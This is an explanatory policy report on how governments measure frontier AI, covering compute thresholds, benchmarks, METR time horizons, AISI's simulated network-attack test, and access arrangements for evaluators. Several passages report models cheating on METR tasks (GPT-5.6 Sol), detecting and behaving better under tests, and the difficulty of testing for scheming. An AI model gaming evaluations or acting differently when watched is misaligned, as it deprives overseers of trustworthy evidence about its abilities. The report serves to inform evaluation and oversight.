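A regulator can check the amount of computing a company reports against its hardware. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, and keeps them running at 40 percent of that speed. It will reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. If the company rented the chips for three months but reported 10^25 FLOP, an inspector could ask how it used them for the other two months.

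President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the government on any model whose training took more than 10^26 FLOP, including the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce any serious risks. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

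No experiment had shown that models become dangerous at either threshold. The American order also set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, so its drafters knew that the same amount of computation could pose different risks in different kinds of model.

### How the threshold ages

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less arithmetic. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, has estimated the gain for language models at roughly threefold a year. If that rate holds, matching the performance of a model that needed 10^25 FLOP would take about 1/27 as much three years later.

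| Years later | Compute needed to match the original 10^25 model | What a new 10^25 model would have needed originally |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 2.7 × 10^26 |

By the third year, a model trained with just under the European compute threshold could match one that would originally have needed well over the American threshold. This resembles the site bias in nuclear monitoring, where a single formula misestimated the yield of explosions in different types of rock, but the error in compute thresholds grows every year.

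Developers have also changed how they use compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used less training compute for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for GPT-4.5, released that February. OpenAI does not publish the figures, but the estimate fits the wider pattern. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the year's gains had come largely without larger training runs. Developers were relying more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training favours the attempts that succeed. A model can also give better answers by working on each one for longer, but training compute does not include that extra work.

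A threshold set in 2024 may go out of date sooner than the table suggests. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause and attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

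### Keeping it as a first filter

Even so, there is a good case for keeping a compute threshold to decide which models deserve a closer look. A developer can easily calculate training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. Training with 10^25 FLOP is expensive, so the threshold spares universities and small firms. Wrongly flagging a harmless model also does little damage, because the model only has to go through some tests.

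Missing a dangerous model below the threshold could do much more damage. A government could lower the threshold each year to keep pace with efficiency, but after three years at the rate above it would be 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, and many more developers would have to report. A threshold therefore can't both track capability and keep the number of regulated firms small for long. The European rule partly avoids this problem by letting the Commission designate models on other grounds, but officials then need other evidence of what a model can do.

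In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that would account for efficiency. According to the newsletter writer Zvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI published how its models' perplexity had improved over time and suggested using this to pace development. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word-piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower number. Two models with the same perplexity on the same text predict it equally well, however much arithmetic each one took. But OpenAI's figures cover only pretraining, the first stage of training, so they would miss gains from the reinforcement learning that follows, which produced much of the progress of 2025.

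### Tests that wear out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. Unlike training compute, it measures what a model can do. But it stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right, which researchers call saturation.

Scores can rise quickly even on hard tests. FrontierMath, from Epoch AI, is a set of mathematics problems that take experts hours or days to solve. Bengio and colleagues report that the best score on it rose from about 10 percent at the beginning of 2025 to about 25 percent that October. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, leading models went from about 75 percent in December 2024 to 85 percent, which left little room to tell better models apart. The European Union needed more than three years to pass its AI Act, so a law that named a particular benchmark could be out of date before it took effect.

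Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that when a harder benchmark replaces a saturated one, the new scores are not comparable with the old ones, so nobody can draw a long trend line through them. It adds that by 2018 language models were beating people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most work.

The questions can also be wrong, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in open-source software. A model writes a repair, and automatic tests check whether it works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of them, about 82 problems or 16 percent of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A model that has memorized the published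 repair may pass a faulty test that rejects an equally good repair from another model. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore partly reflect memorization.

OpenAI helped produce SWE-bench Verified and commissioned much of FrontierMath. Whittlestone and Clark's prediction that companies would pay for the measures seems to have held up. It is less clear that the measures served the companies' interests, since OpenAI published the evidence against SWE-bench.

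### The software around the model

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that gives it information, stores its notes and carries out the actions it chooses. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how staff choose a harness using a small set of practice tasks and fix failures that don't reflect the model's ability before running the main test. They also check whether the model was allowed to produce enough text, since a model that reaches the limit may fail a task it could have finished.

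Using the same harness for every model makes scores easier to compare, but that harness may suit some models better than others. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR tested most models with one harness and modified it slightly for two of OpenAI's, o1 and o1-preview. Adapting the harness to each model gives a better idea of what a skilled user can get out of the model. An official who wants to know whether a model can do something dangerous should care more about that than about easy comparison, so someone has to search for the best harness, and they can't be completely sure they have found it.

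Benchmarks also have the same weakness as the old exhaust test, because developers know roughly what the tasks look like. Bengio and colleagues note that some developers tune their models for benchmarks in ways that carry over poorly to real use. Some models also detect when they are being tested.

### The length of a task

The third unit came from METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed measuring a model by its time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes, which is usually much shorter.

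Task length gave researchers a scale that did not saturate the way individual benchmarks did. It covers both one-second and eight-hour tasks, so METR could compare GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, with models that write complex programs. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. Politicians could also understand the measure, because "this model does tasks that take an engineer two hours" means more to most people than 10^25 FLOP.

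METR gets the number as follows:

1. It pays experts in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete each task, and averages their successful times. Where nobody finished a task, a researcher estimates the time.
2. It runs the model on about 230 tasks, several times each, and scores every attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. It fits a curve to the results that gives the chance of success for a task of any length.
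4. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

METR (2026) gives the formula for the curve in a post on its modelling assumptions. It amounts to

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50 percent horizon and β says how quickly the model gets worse as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction in brackets is one and the chance is a half.

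For example, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model, which Anthropic released in November 2025, has a horizon on METR's older task set of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent success but only 27 minutes at 80 percent. Fitting the curve to those two figures gives a β of about 0.58, and the formula then gives the chance of success at other task lengths.

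| Time a skilled person needs | Chance that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

Each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by about a third, with no sudden drop at the horizon. A model with a horizon of just under five hours should therefore still complete about one in three 16-hour tasks, and fail more than a quarter of one-hour tasks.

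Whether a 33 percent success rate is useful depends on who is using the model. A company that hands over a two-day job and can't easily check the result would find the model useless. Someone who can easily check the result, such as a hacker who either gets into a computer or doesn't, can just try again. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be about 98 percent, but they are not really independent. METR reports that, on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only tasks where trying again would help.

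Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50 percent threshold doesn't measure reliability, and would like to see figures for 95 or 99 percent. The formula for Claude Opus 4.5 gives a 99 percent horizon of about seven seconds. It isn't safe to conclude from this that the model is unreliable on anything longer, because models occasionally fail very easy tasks for odd reasons, which makes the curve fit badly at that end. METR says that measuring a 99 percent horizon properly would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

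### Where the scale runs out

Any measure is least accurate near the limit of its range, and by early 2026 the best models had reached that limit. To estimate a model's ability, METR needs some tasks that the model usually fails, but none of its tasks took a person more than 30 hours. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. An official given only the 12-hour figure could easily think the model's ability is known much more precisely than it is.

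METR's own post shows how much the figure for Opus 4.6 moves with choices that a reasonable person could make either way:

- Leaving out the tasks that are publicly available cuts it from 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.
- Treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task cuts it by 10 to 15 percent.
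- Pretending that the model never failed a task under 15 minutes cuts it from 12 hours to 9. A better performance gives a worse score, because the curve becomes steeper.

The human times are also rough. METR calculates that 80 percent of single attempts by its experts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. In March 2026 it corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models by up to about a fifth. Since May 2026 its chart has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

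A month later the method failed for a different reason. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on so many tasks that the result depended on how METR handled the cheating, and METR (2026) published three values.

| How METR treated attempts that cheated | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
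| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Far outside the range METR trusts |

METR said it did not consider any of these measurements robust. Counting cheating as failure underrates a model that could have done the task honestly, counting it as success credits a model with work it didn't do, and leaving it out removes several of the long tasks that provide the most information. The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that adds thousands of pounds when someone puts on boots.

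More tasks would narrow the intervals but would not settle how to count attempts in which the model cheats. The cheating also seems informative in itself. To a government worried about losing control of such systems, it may matter more that a model often cheats than whether its horizon is 11 hours or 71.

### Whether an hour is always an hour

The common reading of the METR chart, that AI gets better at a steady or rising rate, holds only if a doubling in task length means the same at both ends of the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models, estimating how hard each length of task is for AI instead of assuming it. Difficulty hardly rose with length between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours,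 although both are tenfold increases.

Some of the rapid growth in earlier horizons may therefore have come from models crossing an easy stretch of the task range. This does not change the order of the models or suggest that recent progress has been slow. If anything, gains beyond half an hour were harder to get than they looked. *How to game the METR plot* similarly criticizes the shortage of tasks in some parts of the range, where solving one more is almost enough to keep a new model on the trend.

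The more serious doubt is about validity, because METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and most jobs are not like that. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are so contrived, and the sample of human experts so small and biased, that the benchmark shows almost nothing of substance. That goes too far. METR had listed most of these limits itself, and a model that finishes more and longer programming tasks than its predecessor has surely improved at something. But Witkin is right that nobody should read "8 hours" as a day's work in an office. METR says its times reflect how long the tasks would take a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, and it expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

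### A check against real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, estimates how often AI agents completed the company's real research tasks on their own.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October the agents were still failing more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, eight months after METR had estimated a public model's time horizon at 12 hours. Their success rate ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

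Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that the METR chart badly misleads people about both the level and the growth of AI's abilities, and that the gap with reality is widening. He seems right about the level, but the growth is harder to judge. Putting OpenAI's four figures into METR's formula, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two bands, gives a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. That is a doubling about every five months, close to METR's trend. The 80 percent horizon, calculated the same way, hardly grew, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October.

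This exercise is very rough, because it fits a curve through two points and the 80 percent figures lie well outside the range of the data. OpenAI also estimated the success rates itself, and its researchers may have given the agents different work in October than in March. But the exercise suggests why well-informed people disagree. Naam emphasises the 80 percent figures, where progress looks slow, while many of the alarming forecasts use 50 percent.

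Epoch AI finds that AI progress sped up on several measures in 2024, around the time that models trained with reinforcement learning appeared. It warns that these measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

### Longer tasks and human judges

METR has since tried to extend its methods in two ways, one of which is to count money instead of hours. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement for the same cost. The agent is better value only below that budget. METR tried the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people spent about $2,500 for each one percent gain in speed, and that the horizons of six models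 ranged from $0 to $3,300. The measure gives partial credit, so it has no fixed ceiling. But METR has tested it on only one contest so far, and considers its estimate of the human cost, which it based partly on interviews with two contributors, very uncertain.

The other is to add harder tasks. In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that the update includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

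These tasks probably measure something closer to what governments want to know, such as whether AI could take over the work of AI researchers. But the scores are harder to defend. Anyone can rerun an automatic test and see whether a program works, but a company that dislikes its score on the new tasks can say that METR's staff have poor judgment about tests. The Army Corps of Engineers had much the same problem when it asked Congress to trust its engineers about dams.

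## Public testing of AI and access to the systems, 2023 to 2026

Most of the measurements of AI systems available to officials by 2026 came from AI companies or from private groups such as METR. To check them, a government needs its own testers and access to the model from its developer, preferably before public release. Several governments have built capable testing teams since 2023, but getting access has been harder.

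### The British and American testers

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. According to *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, the institute is the best-funded government agency that regularly tests leading models. It has no legal power to make developers provide a model, so it depends on their cooperation.

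Its American counterpart has had three names. The Biden administration announced an AI Safety Institute in 2023 and opened it in February 2024 at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before and after release, though the agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). In June 2025 the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the name, calling it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

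The centre's remit changed too. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* limits its national security work to "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The centre also assesses foreign systems and represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. It has a conflict of interest because it tests American models while defending their makers abroad, though this does not make its measurements wrong. Much of the technical work continued after the change of name. NIST lists joint tests with the British institute under the first name and evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek under the second.

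### A British test from start to finish

AISI's best-known test is a simulated attack on a company's computer network, which it calls "The Last Ones". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes how it ran the test on a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. The process went as follows:

1. Anthropic gave AISI access to the model before releasing it.
2. AISI's experts had already built the network, which has about 20 machines, and an attack on it that takes 32 steps. The attacker has to find weaknesses, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and finally take data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours.
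3. AISI connected the model to standard security-testing tools and told it to attack. Each attempt could use up to 100 million word-pieces of text, known as tokens.
4. The model made ten separate attempts.
5. AISI published the average number of steps completed, the number of attempts that reached the end, and the main differences between its network and a real one.

The steps fall into nine groups. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that testers can give a model partial credit for the milestones it reaches. They can then distinguish between two models that both fail to finish.

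Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, completed 16. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and reported the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The last column of the table shows 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the number of attempts.

| Model | Attempts that reached the end | Success rates consistent with the result |
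|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

One success shows that a model can complete the attack, but ten attempts are too few to rank models that succeed some of the time. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished twice as often as the first, which could be luck. But it also completed a second simulated network, which the first version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts, so it was probably better. Both versions had the same name, so an official who had read only the first result would have had an outdated idea of what the model could do.

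The network had no defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that the first version could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, and said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends this kind of care and suggests asking what any safety test measured and which claims the measurement supports.

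The token limit also affects the results. AISI runs shorter hacking tasks with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones. Even with that limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the limit. AISI acknowledges that the limit understates what the models can do, and on the simulated network the models' performance was still improving at 100 million tokens. METR's use of a single harness can also understate what models can do.

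### Ten members agree on some rules

In November 2024 the two institutes formed an international network with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. In December 2025 the members replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in the network's name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science", and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

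The network published its first best-practice document in July 2026. International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is mostly about avoiding mistakes that make a score meaningless. One of the commonest is to adjust the instructions until a model does well on some questions, and then to report its score on those same questions. The members recommend dividing the questions into three separate sets:

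| Set | Suggested size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2 to 5 questions | Finding out how the model behaves |
| Tuning | 70–80% of the questions | Improving the instructions and settings |
| Evaluation | 20–30% of the questions | The reported score only |

Testers should also repeat each question, report the uncertainty, and keep full records of what the model did. Someone should read some of those records, because a model may have found the answers online or misunderstood the task, and neither problem would be visible in the average score.

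The document covers only existing automated tests. It leaves out tests of AI agents, tests of safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous, and the interpretation of results. It therefore excludes the British network attack and most of what a government worried about hacking or weapons would want to know. This was probably a sensible place to begin, since ten governments can agree more easily on how to divide a set of questions than on how dangerous a model is. Some members have tried the harder tests together. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a joint exercise led by Britain, Singapore and Japan that tested agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking.

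### Why testers keep questions secret

Testers keep questions secret to stop models from memorising the answers in training, as some may have done with SWE-bench Verified. Memorised answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model could answer 50 percent of a test's questions without memorising any, but it has memorised the answers to a fifth of them. It gets that fifth right and half of the rest, so it scores 60 percent. A better model that can answer 55 percent and has never seen the test scores 55 percent. It ranks below the worse model, and readers cannot detect the error from the scores alone.

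In July 2026 NIST launched a programme to test AI models on questions that it keeps out of their training data. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, researchers submit original questions in their own field, initially quantum science, genomics or public safety, and learn how leading models perform on them. Developers submit models and learn how their scores compare with others'.

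The American centre worked with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI, on a secret set of 600 chemistry questions called DualChem. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the government chose the subject and Scale's experts wrote the questions, which concern procedures that could produce either useful or harmful substances. Scale then tested about 30 models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly. The best model answered about 67 percent correctly. With 600 questions, chance would shift a score by only about four percentage points either way, so it does not explain the gap. Models also answered most of the questions they had themselves identified as potentially dangerous.

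Test questions are hard to keep secret because many leading models run only on their developers' computers, so a tester normally has to send the questions to the company being tested. Alternatively, the developer could hand over the model, which it may regard as its most valuable secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that outside testing will work well only if both sides can protect their secrets. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial of one solution, which *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes as using cryptographically secure environments. In a system of this kind, the model answers the questions inside a sealed computer that releases only the results.

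By contrast, Taylor (2026), who set up the American centre, wants governments to check powerful systems against benchmarks that are "public and interpretable" (*AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*). A good reason to publish benchmarks is that secret questions can be wrong too. OpenAI's auditors found the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified by examining individual problems, which outsiders cannot do with DualChem. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method and some retired questions, and let an independent reviewer inspect the rest. The Canadian institute takes a similar position in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which favours openness about methods but would withhold dangerous details and anything that could contaminate a test.

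### Four routes to access

Governments and outside testers have gained access to AI systems through voluntary agreements, evaluators working inside companies, audits required by law, and powers to compel access. China's filing system is also compulsory, but developers do much of the testing themselves. The table compares these arrangements by who controls the test. Because contracts differ, the entries for private evaluators and auditors describe usual practice.

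| Route | Who pays | Who chooses the questions | Who sees the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary test by a government institute | Taxpayers | The institute | The institute and the developer; the public sees a summary |
| Outside evaluator under the White House accord | The developer | The evaluator, on terms the developer accepts | Both of them, and anyone they agree to tell |
| Evaluator inside a company | The developer or the evaluator's donors | The evaluator, on terms the developer accepts | The evaluator, who may need permission to publish |
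| Audit required by law | The developer | The auditor, on subjects set by law | The auditor, the developer and anyone the law names |
| European Commission's powers | The European Union | The Commission | The Commission, under confidentiality rules |
| China's filing system | The developer | The developer, from an official list of risks | Regulators; the public sees a list of approved services |

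The American centre signed more voluntary agreements with AI companies in May 2026. In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing how well models can hack, Stanciuc reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). At the end of September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed an accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they promised to monitor their systems' abilities and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

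Anthropic and OpenAI went further that month by committing to let outside evaluators observe their operations. An evaluator who works inside a company can see what a test of the finished model would miss, such as a warning that managers ignored. But the company can usually end the arrangement, and an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften criticism.

Illinois law requires outside audits, so a developer there cannot avoid one by declining to sign an agreement. California's registry of AI auditors makes it easier to identify them. Neither measure by itself removes the problem of developers paying for their own inspections, as steamboat owners did under the Act of 1838. A regulator could reduce the problem by assigning auditors or collecting the fees itself.

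The European Commission has had the strongest powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can require a developer to hand over documents and give access to a model, including its source code, and it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission chooses which models to examine and, unlike the British institute, does not need an invitation. By December 2026 it had held these powers for only four months, too short to judge how well it would use them.

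China began requiring companies to file details of some recommendation algorithms in 2022, and extended the system to generative AI services in 2023. The rules apply to services that could influence public opinion. Before offering such a service to the public, a company must assess its security and file the results with the authorities. Official guidance from February 2024 tells companies to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, many of which concern political content, discrimination or privacy. For a model to pass, reviewers must find at least 90 percent of a sample of its answers acceptable. The filings give Chinese regulators a broad record of which services exist, but a model that passes the tests could still be very good at hacking.

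### When access produces evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses how to make the results useful when companies keep their promises to admit evaluators. A developer could let an evaluator into its offices for two days, show them a model with the safeguards already switched on, and forbid them to publish. It could then truthfully announce that an outsider had examined the model, but readers of the announcement would learn almost nothing about whether the model is safe.

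Outside evaluators often receive limited access, limited information and little time, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The European Union's code of practice for developers calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the testers that lack the time and access for rigorous work include the American government's own centre.

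Better access would help, but many evaluators also doubt their own methods. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results are informative about a model outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that each step from a single model to a system of several agents adds sources of variation, and called the situation "a mess". In 2025 AISI published a report criticising tests for scheming, in which researchers look for signs that a model is secretly pursuing its own aims. Many of these tests "lack hypotheses and control conditions", according to the report, as quoted in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*

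Some of these faults are fairly easy to fix. The international network recommends that testers write down their methods and objectives before they receive a model, which makes it harder to choose a flattering comparison afterwards. Other faults may not be fixable soon. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that evaluators now need to examine a model's internal workings, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Apollo would benefit from deeper access, but its argument is sound, because an evaluator who can only send questions and read the answers has no independent way to check whether the model is behaving normally.

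### Whether voluntary access is enough

The case for voluntary agreements is that they work quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs six months after the American institute opened. European legislators adopted the AI Act the same year, but the Commission could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. By then AISI had already run its network attack test on several generations of models. A voluntary tester can also change its methods whenever a test becomes too easy, and developers may share more with an institute that cannot punish them.

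The argument against relying on this access is that it can be withdrawn. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British until American officials had judged the models secure. Anthropic did not give AISI the latest version of Mythos and did not explain why. The American government reversed its policy in October, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*. Asked whether this would last, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country using someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

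Voluntary testing can also leave the public with very little information. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for details of the American framework for testing AI systems' hacking abilities. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reports criticism that the agencies had disclosed hardly anything about their tests. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. There may be good reasons to hide the test questions, but hiding how the framework works is harder to justify, because outsiders then cannot tell whether passing means anything.

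Voluntary agreements seem to have produced more published evidence than compulsory powers so far, but they depend on developers' goodwill, which may disappear when a test result threatens a product. The two routes also support each other, since a developer that knows the Commission could force it to open its model has more reason to cooperate with a friendlier tester first. Governments can also use their position as customers. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that existing American laws on procurement and performance measurement already authorise continuing evaluation, and the American centre has agreed to support tests of AI that federal agencies buy.

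### The comparison with nuclear verification

Outsiders can measure less about an AI model than about a nuclear explosion. This limits the comparison with nuclear arms control that people who want international oversight of AI often make, though it is useful on some points. Seismologists in Norway could estimate the size of a Soviet explosion without anyone's permission. A model being tested in a company's own data centre sends out no signal that can be measured from a distance. Testing it depends on the developer's cooperation, just as using the CORRTEX cable system depended on the host country's.

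Governments do not, however, need a developer's invitation to test models whose weights anyone can download. The American centre has tested two such Chinese models, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. AISI found that in 2025 downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at hacking, and that the gap had since narrowed. Testing them therefore gives governments some idea of what closed models could do several months earlier, but no information about the newest ones.

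When several institutes test the same AI model, they can find out whether their methods agree, much as two seismographs can record the same nuclear explosion. The American and Soviet governments could also calibrate their formulas against explosions of known yield. But nobody knows the true danger of any AI model, so institutes that agree could all be wrong in the same way. Records of real incidents may eventually provide a partial check.

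A nuclear yield is also a single quantity that stays the same however many people measure it, whereas AISI's results changed with the token budget and the version of the model. An agreement that limited AI models by their performance on such a test would have to specify the version, the budget, the tools and the number of attempts, and somebody would have to update these regularly.

AI testing probably resembles nuclear inspection most closely in its need for secrecy. Inspectors must confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead without learning how to build one, so engineers have designed instruments that reveal only whether the object passes. Google DeepMind's double-blind trial applies a similar idea to AI. If the method proves reliable, rival countries could use it to test each other's models without exposing the weights or the test questions. It would not by itself prove that the model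 inside the sealed computer is the one the developer uses.

In October 2026 about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee how developers contain models that can hack. Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) says that they thought voluntary commitments were not enough, while the European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the AI Act was enough to address the risks from rogue systems. Such a body would need both good instruments and an agreed right to inspect, and the nuclear negotiators of 1958 to 1963 never settled the question of inspection rights.

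## Counting AI use, jobs and incidents, 2018 to 2026

Officials have to collect data on how many firms use an AI model, whose jobs it affects and how often it causes harm, because testing the model does not show these things. By 2026 they were counting use and jobs regularly and had begun to collect reports of incidents, but the results depended heavily on what they chose to include.

### How many firms use AI

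The US Census Bureau asked about AI in its 2018 Annual Business Survey. McElheran, Li and colleagues reported in *AI Adoption in America* (2024) that fewer than 6 percent of firms used any of the five technologies they counted, which included voice recognition and self-guided vehicles. In September 2023 a newer survey measured AI use at only 3.7 percent. Use is unlikely to have fallen, since ChatGPT had come out in the meantime, and the two surveys had asked about different things.

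The newer survey collects data every two weeks and represents all non-farm American businesses with employees, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2025). The survey originally asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". In November 2025, the Bureau began asking about use in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that used a chatbot to write advertisements or organise its tax records could answer no to the first question and yes to the second.

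The earliest figure in the table comes from the research group Employ America, the next three from another research group, EIG, and the range for the following months from the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

| Date | Where the firm used AI | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | "Producing goods or services" | 3.7% |
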